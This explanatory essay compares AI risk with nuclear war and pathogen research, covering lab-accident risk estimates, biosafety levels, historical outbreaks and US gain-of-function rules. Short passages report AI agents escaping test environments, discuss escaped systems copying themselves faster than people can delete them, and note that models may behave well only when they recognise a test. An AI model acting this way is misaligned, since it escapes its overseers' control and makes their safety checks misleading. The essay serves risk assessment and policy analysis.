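Eighty years without a nuclear war does not show that the yearly risk is tiny. If the yearly chance of a nuclear war is a constant *p*, the chance of at least one in 80 years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^80.

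| Chance of nuclear war per year | At least one war in 80 years | No war in 80 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8% | 92% |
| 0.5% | 33% | 67% |
| 1% | 55% | 45% |
| 2% | 80% | 20% |

If the risk of nuclear war were 1% a year, the chance of going eighty years without one would be about 45%. At 2% a year, it would still be about one in five. Eighty years without nuclear war is therefore evidence against a very high annual risk, but it doesn't help much in distinguishing between lower risks that would still matter enormously over the next eighty years. The risk has presumably also varied, and was far higher in October 1962 than in most other months.

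Survivorship makes the record harder still to interpret. Suppose someone initially thinks a yearly nuclear war risk of 0.1% is as likely as one of 2%. After eighty years without a nuclear war, ordinary reasoning raises the probability of the lower risk to about 82%. But if a nuclear war would have killed everybody, anyone who looks back will find a record without one, whichever risk was true.

Some philosophers hold that evidence people were bound to see can't favour either view, so the odds should stay even. Others reply that people are more likely to be alive to look back if the risk was low, so the 82% figure stands.

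The problem applies fully to extinction but only partly to nuclear war, since even the largest simulated war leaves survivors who could record it. Near misses are more useful evidence because people live through them whether the underlying risk is high or low.

### Whether fright produced the agreements

A hopeful reading of the Cold War is that the superpowers learned some restraint from each scare. The hotline between Washington and Moscow is the best evidence for this reading. During the Cuban crisis, messages between the two leaders took hours to arrive. In June 1963, eight months after the crisis, the two governments agreed to set up a direct link.

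The test ban of August 1963 fits this pattern less well. Worldwide alarm about fallout began with the Castle Bravo accident of 1954, which dropped radioactive ash on a Japanese fishing boat. All 23 crew fell ill and one died within months. Negotiations on a ban opened in 1958, four years before the Cuban missile crisis, though the crisis probably helped to finish them. The treaty banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but still allowed them underground, where both powers went on to carry out more tests than they had before. It dealt with fallout, the harm people had already seen, but did little about the danger of war.

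The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which most states promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, was less a response to any single scare. France had tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, and neither superpower wanted many more nuclear states. According to one work Hatz reviewed, the treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

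Fear after the Cuban missile crisis also drove an arms buildup. Soviet leaders had backed down from a position of weakness, and by 1970 their stock of warheads had more than tripled. Later restraint has not lasted either. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, reports that the United States, Russia and China are all seeking to upgrade their arsenals.

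### Whether AI is in 1934 or 1941

By 1941 British physicists could say how a bomb would work, roughly how much uranium it needed and how large the explosion would be. A desert test four years later showed they were right. Nobody can give a similar account of an AI catastrophe. Experts still disagree about how one would happen, and Zaidi and Dafoe note that AI accidents are harder to picture and more theoretical.

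Szilard was right in 1934 even though he lacked a mechanism, and people who fear AI can cite him as a precedent. But most people who lack a mechanism never find one. The evidence about AI is better than Szilard's in one respect, because he had no chain reaction to examine, whereas researchers can test AI systems and have already seen some of them pursue goals that nobody intended.

AI researchers can't run an equivalent of the physicists' desert test. The physicists could set off a bomb where it would kill almost nobody, once they had satisfied themselves that it would not ignite the atmosphere. A full test of whether an AI system could permanently escape human control would be the disaster itself if the system succeeded, so researchers can test only for the separate abilities it would need.

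Ord calls the development of the atomic bomb "another traveller's journey in a nearby land". He thinks it can bring dangers to mind but advises against using it as a map for AI. Unlike the bomb, AI is not being developed during a world war, and companies are doing much of the work. Chance also played a large part in the bomb's development, so the same technology might have turned out differently a second time. Ord recommends studying other cases too, including slower ones such as semiconductors.

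He draws one firm lesson, that confident dismissals by eminent scientists are weaker evidence than they seem. Rutherford is a fair example, but a list of dismissed ideas that came true leaves out the ones that were nonsense. Judging how much weight a dismissal deserves would require counting both.

Ord describes how Fermi and Szilard disagreed about what it meant to be "conservative" about a nuclear chain reaction. Fermi thought it meant playing down the chance of one, while Szilard thought it meant assuming one would happen and taking precautions. Ord noticed the same confusion at a 2015 conference on AI in Puerto Rico, where AI researchers thought it was conservative to assume that progress would be no faster than expected, and safety specialists thought it was conservative to assume that it would be faster.

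## Pathogen laboratories and the arithmetic of accidents

Researchers sometimes catch the diseases they study. This has happened often enough for scientists to estimate how likely it is, and some have used the estimates to work out how many people an escaped pathogen might kill.

The best-known calculation came from a dispute over bird flu. In 2012 two teams of virologists, in Wisconsin and Rotterdam, published experiments in which they altered the H5N1 virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which respond to flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed about half the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. The work was meant to show whether the virus could evolve to spread more easily, according to Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research*. Ron Fouchier, who led the Rotterdam team, said it had made "probably one of the most dangerous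 viruses you can make".

Critics objected that the researchers had created a new danger, partly to learn how to defend against it, and that an escape could harm people who had never consented to the risk. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), the epidemiologists Lipsitch and Galvani applied the Nuremberg Code, a set of ethical rules for experiments on people. The code permits an experiment that endangers life only if the benefits offset the risk and could not be obtained more safely.

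AI companies are in a similar position. They build systems that could be dangerous, and one reason they give is that safety research requires such systems. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, says that careful developers who stopped while others carried on would lose the ability to do that research. Everybody else would share the consequences of a failure. The parallel is incomplete, because companies also build AI to sell it, and people hope for benefits from it that are unrelated to defence.

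### Four numbers multiplied together

The calculation for pathogens is a multiplication:

expected deaths = laboratory-years × chance of an infection per laboratory-year × chance that the infection spreads worldwide × deaths in the resulting pandemic

A laboratory-year is one laboratory operating for one year, so ten laboratories operating for five years add up to fifty laboratory-years. Expected deaths are an average over all possible outcomes, and nobody dies in most of those outcomes.

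*Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) estimates the risk of a laboratory accident involving a flu virus that spreads easily and makes people very ill.

| Input | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection per laboratory-year | 0.2% | 0.2% | 4 infections in 2,044 American laboratory-years |
| Worldwide spread after an infection | 5% | 60% | Mathematical models |
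| Share of humanity infected | 24% | 38% | Past flu pandemics |
| Share of the infected who die | 1% | 60% | A weakened strain; recorded human cases of H5N1 |

With the low figures, a pandemic kills about 17 million of the world's 7 billion people and each laboratory-year has a 0.01% chance of causing one, which gives about 1,700 expected deaths per laboratory-year. With the high figures, the pandemic kills 1.6 billion people and the chance is 0.12%, which gives 1.9 million expected deaths. Lipsitch and Inglesby rounded intermediate results and published a range of 2,000 to 1.4 million. They also gave the smaller pandemic's toll as 2 million, apparently by mistake, since their figure of 2,000 requires a toll of about 20 million.

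The high result is more than a thousand times the low one. Most of that gap comes from the fatality rate, which nobody can know for a virus that doesn't exist yet. Separate records from one American government institute show three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about a 1% chance of infection per full-time worker per year. Using that rate raises the expected death toll to between 10,000 and over 10 million per worker-year.

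Averages like these can mislead. Rozell notes in *Assessing and Managing the Risks of Potential Pandemic Pathogen Research* that a 0.1% chance of 999 deaths has the same expected toll as a 99.9% chance of one death, though the two are ethically very different. The chance of a pandemic may be more informative. Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures imply a chance of roughly 1% to 10% for ten laboratories working for ten years.

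### Once in 33 billion years

At a meeting in December 2014, Fouchier said he would prefer no numbers to "ridiculous numbers that make no sense". The next month he published his own estimates in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He accepted the method but argued that American averages were a poor guide to his laboratory, which had much stronger protections. He started from the same records and lowered the risk estimate in steps.

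| Fouchier's adjustment | Divides the risk by |
|---|---|
| None of the four recorded infections involved a virus | 4 |
| Ten people have access, compared with an average of 34 | 3.4 |
| Airtight cabinets, masks, training and work in pairs | 10 |
| Vaccination of staff | 2.9 |
| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 |
| A vaccinated, treated worker gives off less virus | 100 |
| Quarantine | 100 |
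| The virus spreads less well among people | 2 |

Together these steps divide the risk by about 40 million. By Lipsitch and Inglesby's high estimates, one laboratory would cause a pandemic about every 830 years. Fouchier concluded that an infection in his laboratory would spread to others far less than once every 33 billion years. He also thought a 60% fatality rate was unrealistic, because people with mild infections may never see a doctor and so may not be counted.

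His claim about the missing viral infections is weaker than it looks. If the true rate of an event is 3 in *n*, there is about a 5% chance of seeing none in *n* trials. Zero infections in 2,044 laboratory-years therefore can't rule out a rate of 0.15%, which is close to the original 0.2%. The upper limit for viral infections is even higher, because some of those laboratories worked on bacteria.

In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) also objected to most of the other steps. Many workers in the American records already had vaccines and drugs, so subtracting the benefit again counts it twice. They called the factor of 10 arbitrary and found no data behind the factor of 100 for quarantine. They thought treatment was more likely to reduce the amount of virus a worker gives off by a factor of 5 to 8 than by a factor of 100. Fouchier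 had called his estimates conservative, but his critics called them "anticonservative". Fermi and Szilard had similarly disagreed about the word "conservative".

Multiplying the steps also assumes that the safeguards fail independently. Drugs and quarantine both depend on someone noticing the accident, and Rozell cites a study that put the chance of missing an escape at 5% to 15%. If 10% of infections go unnoticed, drugs and quarantine together can reduce the risk at most tenfold, whereas Fouchier assumes they reduce it 500-fold.

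Accidents outside the protected rooms are an even bigger problem for Fouchier's estimate. Staff at American government laboratories had recently sent out dangerous material they believed was harmless, so the receiving laboratories had no reason to take precautions. If one accident in a hundred happens this way, all of his safeguards can't reduce the risk more than a hundredfold, but his figures imply a reduction of more than a millionfold.

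The two sides also disagreed about which accidents counted as evidence. Rozell reports that Fouchier set aside recent accidents that infected nobody, involved other pathogens or happened in less secure laboratories. Fouchier's critics thought these accidents showed that people don't reliably follow the procedures his estimate depends on.

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that the consultancy Gryphon Scientific later put the chance of an accidental pandemic from all such research in the United States at 0.002% to 0.1% a year. That is at most one pandemic every thousand years, but far closer to Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate than to Fouchier's. Fouchier's laboratory may well have been much safer than average, but nobody has enough evidence to support a figure of 33 billion years.

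Fouchier argued that the altered virus was probably less dangerous to people, but that would also make the research less useful. In an example from Lipsitch and Inglesby, three out of four altered strains are weak in humans. The risk falls by three quarters, but health officials who use the results to spot dangerous wild viruses will be wrong three times out of four. Defenders of the research say it has been useful anyway. Troy Sutton, a virologist at Pennsylvania State University, told Undark that wild viruses with similar changes now get priority in vaccine development. AI researchers face a similar choice, because a weak model is safer to study but the results may not hold for a powerful one.

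### Putting AI into the formula

All four terms have rough counterparts in AI, but the evidence for them is much thinner.

| Term | Counterpart in AI | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory-years | Years of work at AI companies, or hours that AI agents run | Companies can count these, but there is no agreed unit |
| Infection | A system gets out of its developer's control, or somebody steals it | Some incidents, no reliable rate |
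| Onward spread | The system copies itself faster than people can shut the copies down | Tests of separate skills, no real case |
| Deaths | Whatever harm the system then does | None, only scenarios and forecasts |

Hours of use are a better measure of exposure to AI accidents than the number of companies, the obvious equivalent of laboratories, because a single company may run millions of copies of a model. But an hour with one model may be far more dangerous than an hour with the model before it. Old laboratory accident records remain useful because a virus in a freezer is about as dangerous next year as it is now, but records from older AI models may not be useful for estimating the risk from newer ones.

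AI agents have already escaped from test environments, but calculating an escape rate would also require knowing how many times agents ran without escaping. Even if a company ran 10,000 tests and saw no escapes, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If customers then started a million similar runs a day, the company could face 300 escapes daily.

An outbreak can keep growing only if each infected person infects more than one other on average. To keep spreading, an escaped AI system would similarly have to make more than one lasting copy of itself before people found and deleted it. Researchers can test whether a model can copy files, buy computing time or hide, but success in each test doesn't show how likely the model is to do all three while people are trying to stop it.

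The last term, deaths, is the hardest to estimate. If someone used AI to make a pathogen, the ordinary figures for pandemics would apply. If an AI system acted on its own, there would be no attack rate or fatality rate to use, and the estimate would depend entirely on the scenario.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is a close AI counterpart to the calculation, but it gives the probabilities in words. The company judges it "very unlikely" that its models have undetected misalignment that is severe and pervasive, meaning harmful goals that show up in many situations. If they do, it considers catastrophic harm only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". These two claims roughly match the terms for infection and spread. Words avoid false precision, but one reader may take "very unlikely" to mean 1 in 20 and another 1 in 10,000, a 500-fold difference in one term.

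The claims may also fail together, as drugs and quarantine may. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test could make the results of several checks misleading at once.

### From biosafety levels to AI safety levels

American laboratories handle microbes at four biosafety levels. At level 1, for low-risk microbes, workers need no special containment equipment. At level 2 they wear protective clothing and work behind lockable doors. The Wisconsin team worked at level 3, with respirators and two pairs of gloves. Level 4 is for pathogens such as Ebola, and workers there may wear full-body suits with their own air supply.

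Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) loosely copied this system. Level 1 covered AI that obviously posed no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. Level 2 covered the company's models at the time, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to help an attacker much. Level 3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act on their own to a limited degree. Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind. Within months, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks.

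Ebola's biosafety level reflects the harm the virus has done to people. Anthropic acknowledged that its upper AI safety levels described systems nobody had built, and compared the task to "building the airplane while flying it". By 2026 it had stopped listing fixed safeguards for future levels because it found this too rigid. It now recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems are safe, though companies may disagree about what counts as a strong argument.

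A pathogen laboratory tries to keep the pathogen inside and doesn't offer the public access to it. A company that releases an AI model as a product does offer access, which changes what containment means. Anthropic separates the dangers of possessing a model, such as theft or escape, from the dangers of letting people use it. Customers send questions to the company's computers and get answers back, so the model's knowledge reaches them even though the model stays on those computers.

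Anthropic uses filters to block dangerous exchanges, but these can fail because nobody has switched them on. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported an eleven-month gap in that protection. The company also has to watch for suspicious users. In September 2026 it said it had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*.

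Even this kind of containment ends if a developer lets people download the model itself. Rozell recommends removing a hazard at the design stage, for instance by experimenting on a harmless strain, so that less depends on procedures. One academic group tried something similar with an AI model trained on genomes, leaving viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data. Within weeks of the model's release, other scientists had trained it on such viruses (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024, *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*).

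### Manheim's case against the comparison

David Manheim, a researcher on catastrophic risks, argues in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* that the differences between the two dangers matter more than the similarities. First, a pathogen attacks bodies, which change little and have evolved defences. AI could also attack computer networks, courts, governments and the economy, few of which were designed to withstand it.

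Commenters replied that pathogens can attack crops and ecosystems too, and that immunologists understand much less about the body than Manheim implied. He answered that medicine at least has reliable, if expensive, ways to find out whether something works. He thought AI developers had no way to verify that a system was safe without deploying it, and that even deployment was a weak test.

Manheim's second difference is that defences against pathogens are better established than those against AI. Governments have public health systems and a ban on biological weapons, and decades of work have made laboratory accidents less common. When he wrote, most plans for limiting harm from AI were theoretical, and only a few thousand people worked on them.

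The third is standards. Doctors and laboratories know which diseases to report and to whom, and researchers generally accept safety rules because they may be the first to fall ill if they are careless. AI developers face no special danger from their own carelessness, which is a good reason not to assume that AI companies will have accident rates like those of laboratories. Manheim also pointed to a lack of rules for AI, but California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require companies to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, as Anthropic noted in February 2026.

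One commenter, Steve, objected that differences can't be "compelling" in general. He said that he and Manheim are much alike in how their hearts work but probably quite different in their taste in films. By Bartha's test, too, a difference matters only if it breaks the connection that a particular argument depends on. Another commenter said Manheim had shown the comparison to be extremely useful, since readers learn about AI by seeing where it differs from biology.

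Manheim accepted that careful people could use the comparison this way, but said that in practice people were using it badly. He objected to saying that AI needs the same regulation as pathogens, but not to specific claims, such as that countries may pursue AI, like biological weapons, without appreciating what happens if it escapes their control. His list of differences supports that objection, but most of them make AI look more dangerous than pathogens, so they give little reason to think the comparison exaggerates the risk.

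### Which research is dangerous

It is hard to say exactly which pathogen research could start a pandemic. The American funding pause of 2014 may have covered just 18 projects. Schuerger and colleagues found about 7,000 papers from 2000 to mid-2022 in which researchers had strengthened or weakened a pathogen. They often did both in the same study, so a rule against strengthening pathogens would also stop some work that weakens them. About a quarter of the papers were about vaccines.

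American officials have used three overlapping terms. "Dual-use research of concern" covers work whose results somebody could directly misapply. "Gain-of-function research of concern" covers work that could produce a highly contagious and highly virulent pathogen. An "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen" is the altered organism itself, so the term excludes anything found in nature. A study showing how to misuse a natural virus could therefore meet the first definition but not the third. Some of the rules also require researchers to predict an experiment's result beforehand, which they often can't do.

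Dangerous capabilities are in one respect easier to define in AI than in viruses, because developers can test a finished model as often as they like before releasing it, whereas nobody could ethically test whether a new virus spreads among people. But developers still have to decide what to test for. Pannu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that researchers had not agreed on which features of a model mattered most. They thought asking whether AI helps with "bioweapons planning" was too narrow, and proposed asking whether it substantially eases work that could cause a pandemic, whatever the user intends.

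Even when developers ask the right question, they need a cut-off. One of Anthropic's current thresholds is whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Whether that help is significant depends on what those people could do without the model, which keeps changing as other tools improve. Anthropic has revised its thresholds several times, and says the one for AI that automates AI research has been difficult to define precisely.

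The same problem arises in deciding which questions a model should answer. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had cut its blocks on biology by about 85% because they were stopping too much harmless work. Anthropic still barred topics such as virology and toxicology, where a vaccine developer and an attacker might ask the same question.

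In February 2026 Anthropic said that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but that this alone didn't show the risk was high. It had supported a trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available before the trials finish.

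## What governments did after laboratory accidents

Pathogen research has a longer record of warnings than AI. Since the 1970s, scientists have forecast disasters, laboratories have had accidents, and two pandemics may have begun with a research mishap. Governments acted on some of these warnings within months and ignored others for decades, and the number of deaths explains little of the difference.

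### A pause before any harm

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into bacteria. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and the bacteria were of a kind that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on the riskiest work of this kind, and as far as anyone knows, they all did.

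In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed to resume most experiments, with stricter precautions for those judged more dangerous. The precautions included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets, and biological ones, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the agreement into rules for its grant holders in 1976.

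The scientists at Asilomar acted on a forecast alone, which is rare, but restraint was fairly easy for them because few laboratories could do the experiments, many of the people running them knew one another, and no company yet sold anything made with these methods. The agreement also did not bind everyone who mattered. Soviet scientists attended the meeting while their government was setting up a secret programme to use the same methods in weapons. The accidents that Berg's colleagues feared never happened, and NIH began relaxing its rules within a few years, so the forecast was probably too gloomy.

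### Two outbreaks in the 1970s

In 1977 an H1N1 flu virus spread from China and the Soviet Union to the rest of the world and killed perhaps 700,000 people. H1N1 had died out in humans twenty years earlier, yet the new virus was almost identical to strains from around 1950. Flu viruses change constantly as they spread, so this one had probably been kept in a freezer for decades. It could have escaped from a laboratory, or researchers could have released it by testing a live vaccine that they had not weakened enough.

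In March 2026 biologists published a study of how seven viruses had evolved before they caused outbreaks (Temple University, *Temple research may help scientists better prepare future pandemics*, 2026). Unlike the others, the 1977 flu virus had genetic changes consistent with growth in a laboratory (UC San Diego, *Recent pandemic viruses jumped to humans without prior adaptation*). Vaccine strains are also grown in laboratories, so the finding doesn't settle whether the outbreak came from a laboratory accident or a vaccine. Neither government admitted to an accident, and the outbreak led to no notable new rules for flu laboratories.

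In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. The Soviet Union had joined the treaty banning biological weapons, so admitting the cause would have revealed a forbidden programme. American intelligence suspected a leak from the plant within a year, but some Western scientists found the meat explanation plausible.

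In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was responsible for the 1979 anthrax leak from a plant in Sverdlovsk. American and Russian scientists later showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. The weapons programme had continued for more than a decade after the leak, and the officials who knew enough to learn from the accident also had the strongest reasons to hide it.

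### Bird flu papers and forgotten vials

The experiments that made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets caused alarm although nothing had gone wrong. In December 2011 an American advisory board asked the two teams to leave the details of their methods out of their papers, mainly because it feared that terrorists would copy them. The next month 39 flu researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

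As at Asilomar, the field was small enough to agree on a pause. But the researchers spent much of it explaining why the work should continue. The board dropped its objection in March 2012 after seeing revised papers. Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute for infectious diseases, argued that the benefit of publishing in full "far outweighs the potential risks", according to Undark. Both papers came out in full that year.

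The accidents of 2014 had a larger effect. In June, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta sent anthrax they wrongly believed was dead to less secure laboratories, possibly exposing dozens of colleagues. In July, workers found smallpox vials from the 1950s in a storeroom on the National Institutes of Health campus. The CDC then disclosed that one of its laboratories had contaminated a mild flu sample with H5N1 bird flu and shipped it to another laboratory, where chickens died.

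No one fell ill. Still, more than 300 scientists signed a statement calling for a pause on experiments that create potential pandemic pathogens (Anderson 2026, *The Case Against Fauci Was Never About the Origins of COVID-19*). In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for such work on flu and two deadly coronavirus diseases, SARS and MERS.

None of the three accidents involved an enhanced pathogen, so the pause would not have prevented any of them. They mattered because critics had argued for years that even good laboratories make mistakes, and CDC had published an account of its own mistakes.

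After the pause ended in December 2017, a panel in the health department was supposed to review projects likely to create enhanced pathogens before NIH paid for them. The funding agencies chose which projects to send, and the panel saw only a handful. According to Anderson, multiple investigations have found this system inadequate.

### Where COVID-19 came from

Most virologists who study the question think the virus passed from animals to people at the Huanan market in Wuhan. The earliest known cases clustered around the market, even among people with no known link to it. Researchers found traces of the virus inside the market, concentrated in the corner where traders sold live mammals, along with genetic material from raccoon dogs and other species that could have carried it. Michael Worobey, who worked on the mapping, put the odds of a coincidence at "1 in 10,000", according to Michigan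 Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026). But nobody has found an infected animal, and officials had the market's animals removed without testing them.

The case that Covid-19 began with a laboratory accident is circumstantial. The Wuhan Institute of Virology studied bat coronaviruses, some of them at biosafety level 2. In 2018 the institute and its American partners proposed inserting a furin cleavage site, a feature that helps a virus enter human cells, into a SARS-like virus. An American military research agency rejected the proposal. The virus that causes Covid-19 has this feature, which its closest known relatives lack. According to Anderson, the institute's database of 22,000 wildlife samples went offline in autumn 2019, and the institute never shared it. But nobody has produced evidence that the institute had a close ancestor of the virus.

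The 2026 study of seven viruses found no sign that SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, had adapted in a laboratory before it reached people. This is evidence against the virus having been grown in a laboratory for a long time, but much weaker evidence against the escape of a wild virus that researchers had collected and barely altered.

A World Health Organization expert group spent more than three years studying the origin of COVID-19. It concluded that the weight of available evidence suggests a spillover from animals (WHO, 2025). It did not rule out a laboratory accident, because China had not shared hundreds of early genetic sequences or details of safety at the Wuhan laboratories.

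American intelligence agencies disagree about the origin of COVID-19. A memo of January 2025 lists the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Energy as favouring a laboratory accident, and four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council as favouring a natural origin. The campaign group U.S. Right to Know obtained the memo and describes it in *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*. The CIA had low confidence in its view, and news reports at the time said the view was not based on new intelligence.

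The Trump administration treats the origin of COVID as settled. In June 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, released documents under the title *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*. Fauci has called that accusation a "ridiculous, majestic leap". U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe* reports that one of the documents, a 2020 assessment by an American national laboratory, concluded that the conditions for an accidental release existed at the Wuhan institute. That conclusion does not establish that a release happened.

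### What an unsolved case does to a warning

In principle, doubt about whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory should weaken its warning only in proportion to that doubt. Someone who puts the chance of a laboratory origin at 20% should count the 15 million excess deaths of 2020 and 2021 as 3 million expected deaths from research, which is far more than all confirmed laboratory accidents have killed. On this reasoning, COVID-19 justified much stricter rules for laboratories, whether or not anyone ever established its origin.

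In practice people argue about the cause of an outbreak first, because each explanation calls for a different remedy that would burden different people. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya has called a laboratory origin "certain" (Zimmer 2026). Yet he has also said that the answer probably doesn't matter for policy, since governments should both watch for animal viruses and tighten laboratory safety, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH hosts lecture*. His advice is sound even for people who think he is wrong about the evidence.

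It is also unclear which research the warning is about. The United States spent roughly $600,000 on work at the Wuhan institute over six years. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist and longtime critic of the institute, says this work "unequivocally" counted as gain-of-function research. Alina Chan, who has made a careful scientific case for a laboratory origin, disagrees, because the researchers were testing natural viruses and had no reason to expect them to spread more easily. If an unaltered virus escaped, a ban on enhancing viruses would not have prevented the escape.

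### The American rules of 2025 and 2026

On 5 May 2025, the day before a broader review policy from 2024 was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), the official text of the order, gave officials 120 days to replace that policy. They issued the replacement on 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline. It is a government policy, although some commentators have called it a second executive order.

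| | Executive order, May 2025 | Policy, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research in the US | Suspends federal funding until a new policy is ready | Bans federal funding |
| Research that could turn out to be dangerous | No separate category | Allows funding only after outside review |
| Research abroad | Ends funding for dangerous work in countries of concern, such as China, or with weak oversight | Bans funding for all life sciences research involving countries or entities of concern |
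| Research without federal money | Orders a strategy within 180 days | Institutions that receive federal life sciences funding must check all their research and report dangerous or potentially dangerous privately funded work every year; the policy only encourages other institutions to adopt similar oversight |
| Design work done only on computers | No mention | Allows it unless a country or entity of concern takes part |
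| Main penalty | Loss of federal funding for up to five years | The same |

The order covered research that seeks or achieves a dangerous result, and the policy adds research with a substantial risk of one. A scientist who unexpectedly gets such a result must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. The policy allows a faster review when the work is urgent in a declared emergency or critical to national security. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirms that the 2025 suspension continues for work already flagged as potentially dangerous until the agency writes its own rules.

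Private research is the largest gap. The U.S. government acknowledges in a footnote to the policy that stopping all such work would take new legislation. Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that no overarching federal law on laboratory safety carries enforceable penalties, except one on handling listed pathogens and toxins. Officials have also redefined the research six times in thirteen years, according to Gounder (2026) in *Fauci hearing fact-check*.

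Some specialists think the restrictions are too strict in some ways and too weak in others. NTI, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, welcomed parts of the 2025 order in *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, but warned that it endangered research that protects people from pandemics. Ralph Baric, a coronavirus researcher, told Undark in 2024 that tighter American rules could push such work into countries with looser ones.

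A new government, which regarded the cause as known, issued the order more than five years after the pandemic began. The scientific evidence had not shifted towards a laboratory origin in that time. The government wrote in the order that COVID-19 had "revealed the risk of such practices".

### Whether a disaster would stop AI development

Some people who worry about AI hope that a limited disaster would frighten governments into acting before a worse one. COVID-19 is the usual argument against that hope:

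1. COVID-19 killed millions of people, and research may have caused it.
2. Governments did not quickly end the research that could cause another such pandemic.
3. An AI disaster would be no clearer a warning than COVID-19 was.
4. An AI disaster would therefore not stop AI development.

The American ban makes the second premise less convincing than it was in 2022, although the ban took five years. The third premise is the weakest. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, disputes it by comparing AI with nuclear power. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. No deaths were confirmed, yet by the essay's account the accident led to regulation so heavy that new American reactors became uneconomic. The public could blame an industry for the accident, whereas most people saw COVID-19 as a natural event. The essay predicts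 that AI research would nearly shut down if reporters could attribute millions of deaths to one large technology company.

Three Mile Island is a weaker precedent than it appears, because the American nuclear industry was already in trouble before the accident. Utilities had been cancelling reactors since the mid-1970s, as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected. One commenter on the essay pointed out that the regulation did not restrict military nuclear work. The AI equivalent might be a ban on ordinary people buying powerful chips while the leading laboratories continued their work.

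The two sides are partly imagining different disasters. The essay describes a company that sells AI agents for household devices, infrastructure or military equipment, where the agents turn on people and everyone knows whose product they are. Another commenter imagined a nuclear warhead going off in a city, with some experts blaming an AI that hacked the controls and others blaming terrorists or bad security. A year later in that scenario, the case against the AI is fairly convincing, but the public has lost interest. An engineered pandemic could be even harder to blame on AI, because investigators would have to show that somebody made the virus, that the person used an AI model, and that the attack would have failed without it.

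A government may be unwilling to stop an AI company even when the company clearly caused an accident. Few people outside virology lose anything when a government stops funding a risky flu experiment, but AI companies have customers, investors and armies that want their products. Commercial success makes a company harder to shut down, though it also makes the company easier to blame because people know its name. In *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (Washington Examiner, 2026), the former New York City politician Joe Borelli compares AI incidents to laboratory leaks and approves of the ban on funding gain-of-function research. But he rejects "that same extreme approach" for AI and asks for mandatory incident reports and some means of pacing development.

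The United States could prevent meltdowns on its own soil by regulating its reactors, but any AI research it banned could move abroad, as Baric fears virology will. The essay's author expects a disaster to delay dangerous AI only a little, and doubts that an AI capable of killing millions would stop at that number. On that view, the argument over public reaction concerns an event that will probably never happen, and a smaller accident is more likely to show how the public would react.

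### Why some warnings worked

| Warning | Deaths | When the cause became public | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene-splicing forecast, 1974 | None | No accident to explain | Voluntary pause at once, federal rules in 1976 |
| H1N1 flu, 1977 | Perhaps 700,000 | Still in dispute | No notable new rules |
| Sverdlovsk anthrax, 1979 | At least 66 | 1992 | Weapons programme continued |
| Bird flu papers, 2011–12 | None | No accident to explain | Voluntary pause for a year |
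| American laboratory lapses, 2014 | None | Within weeks | Funding pause in about four months |
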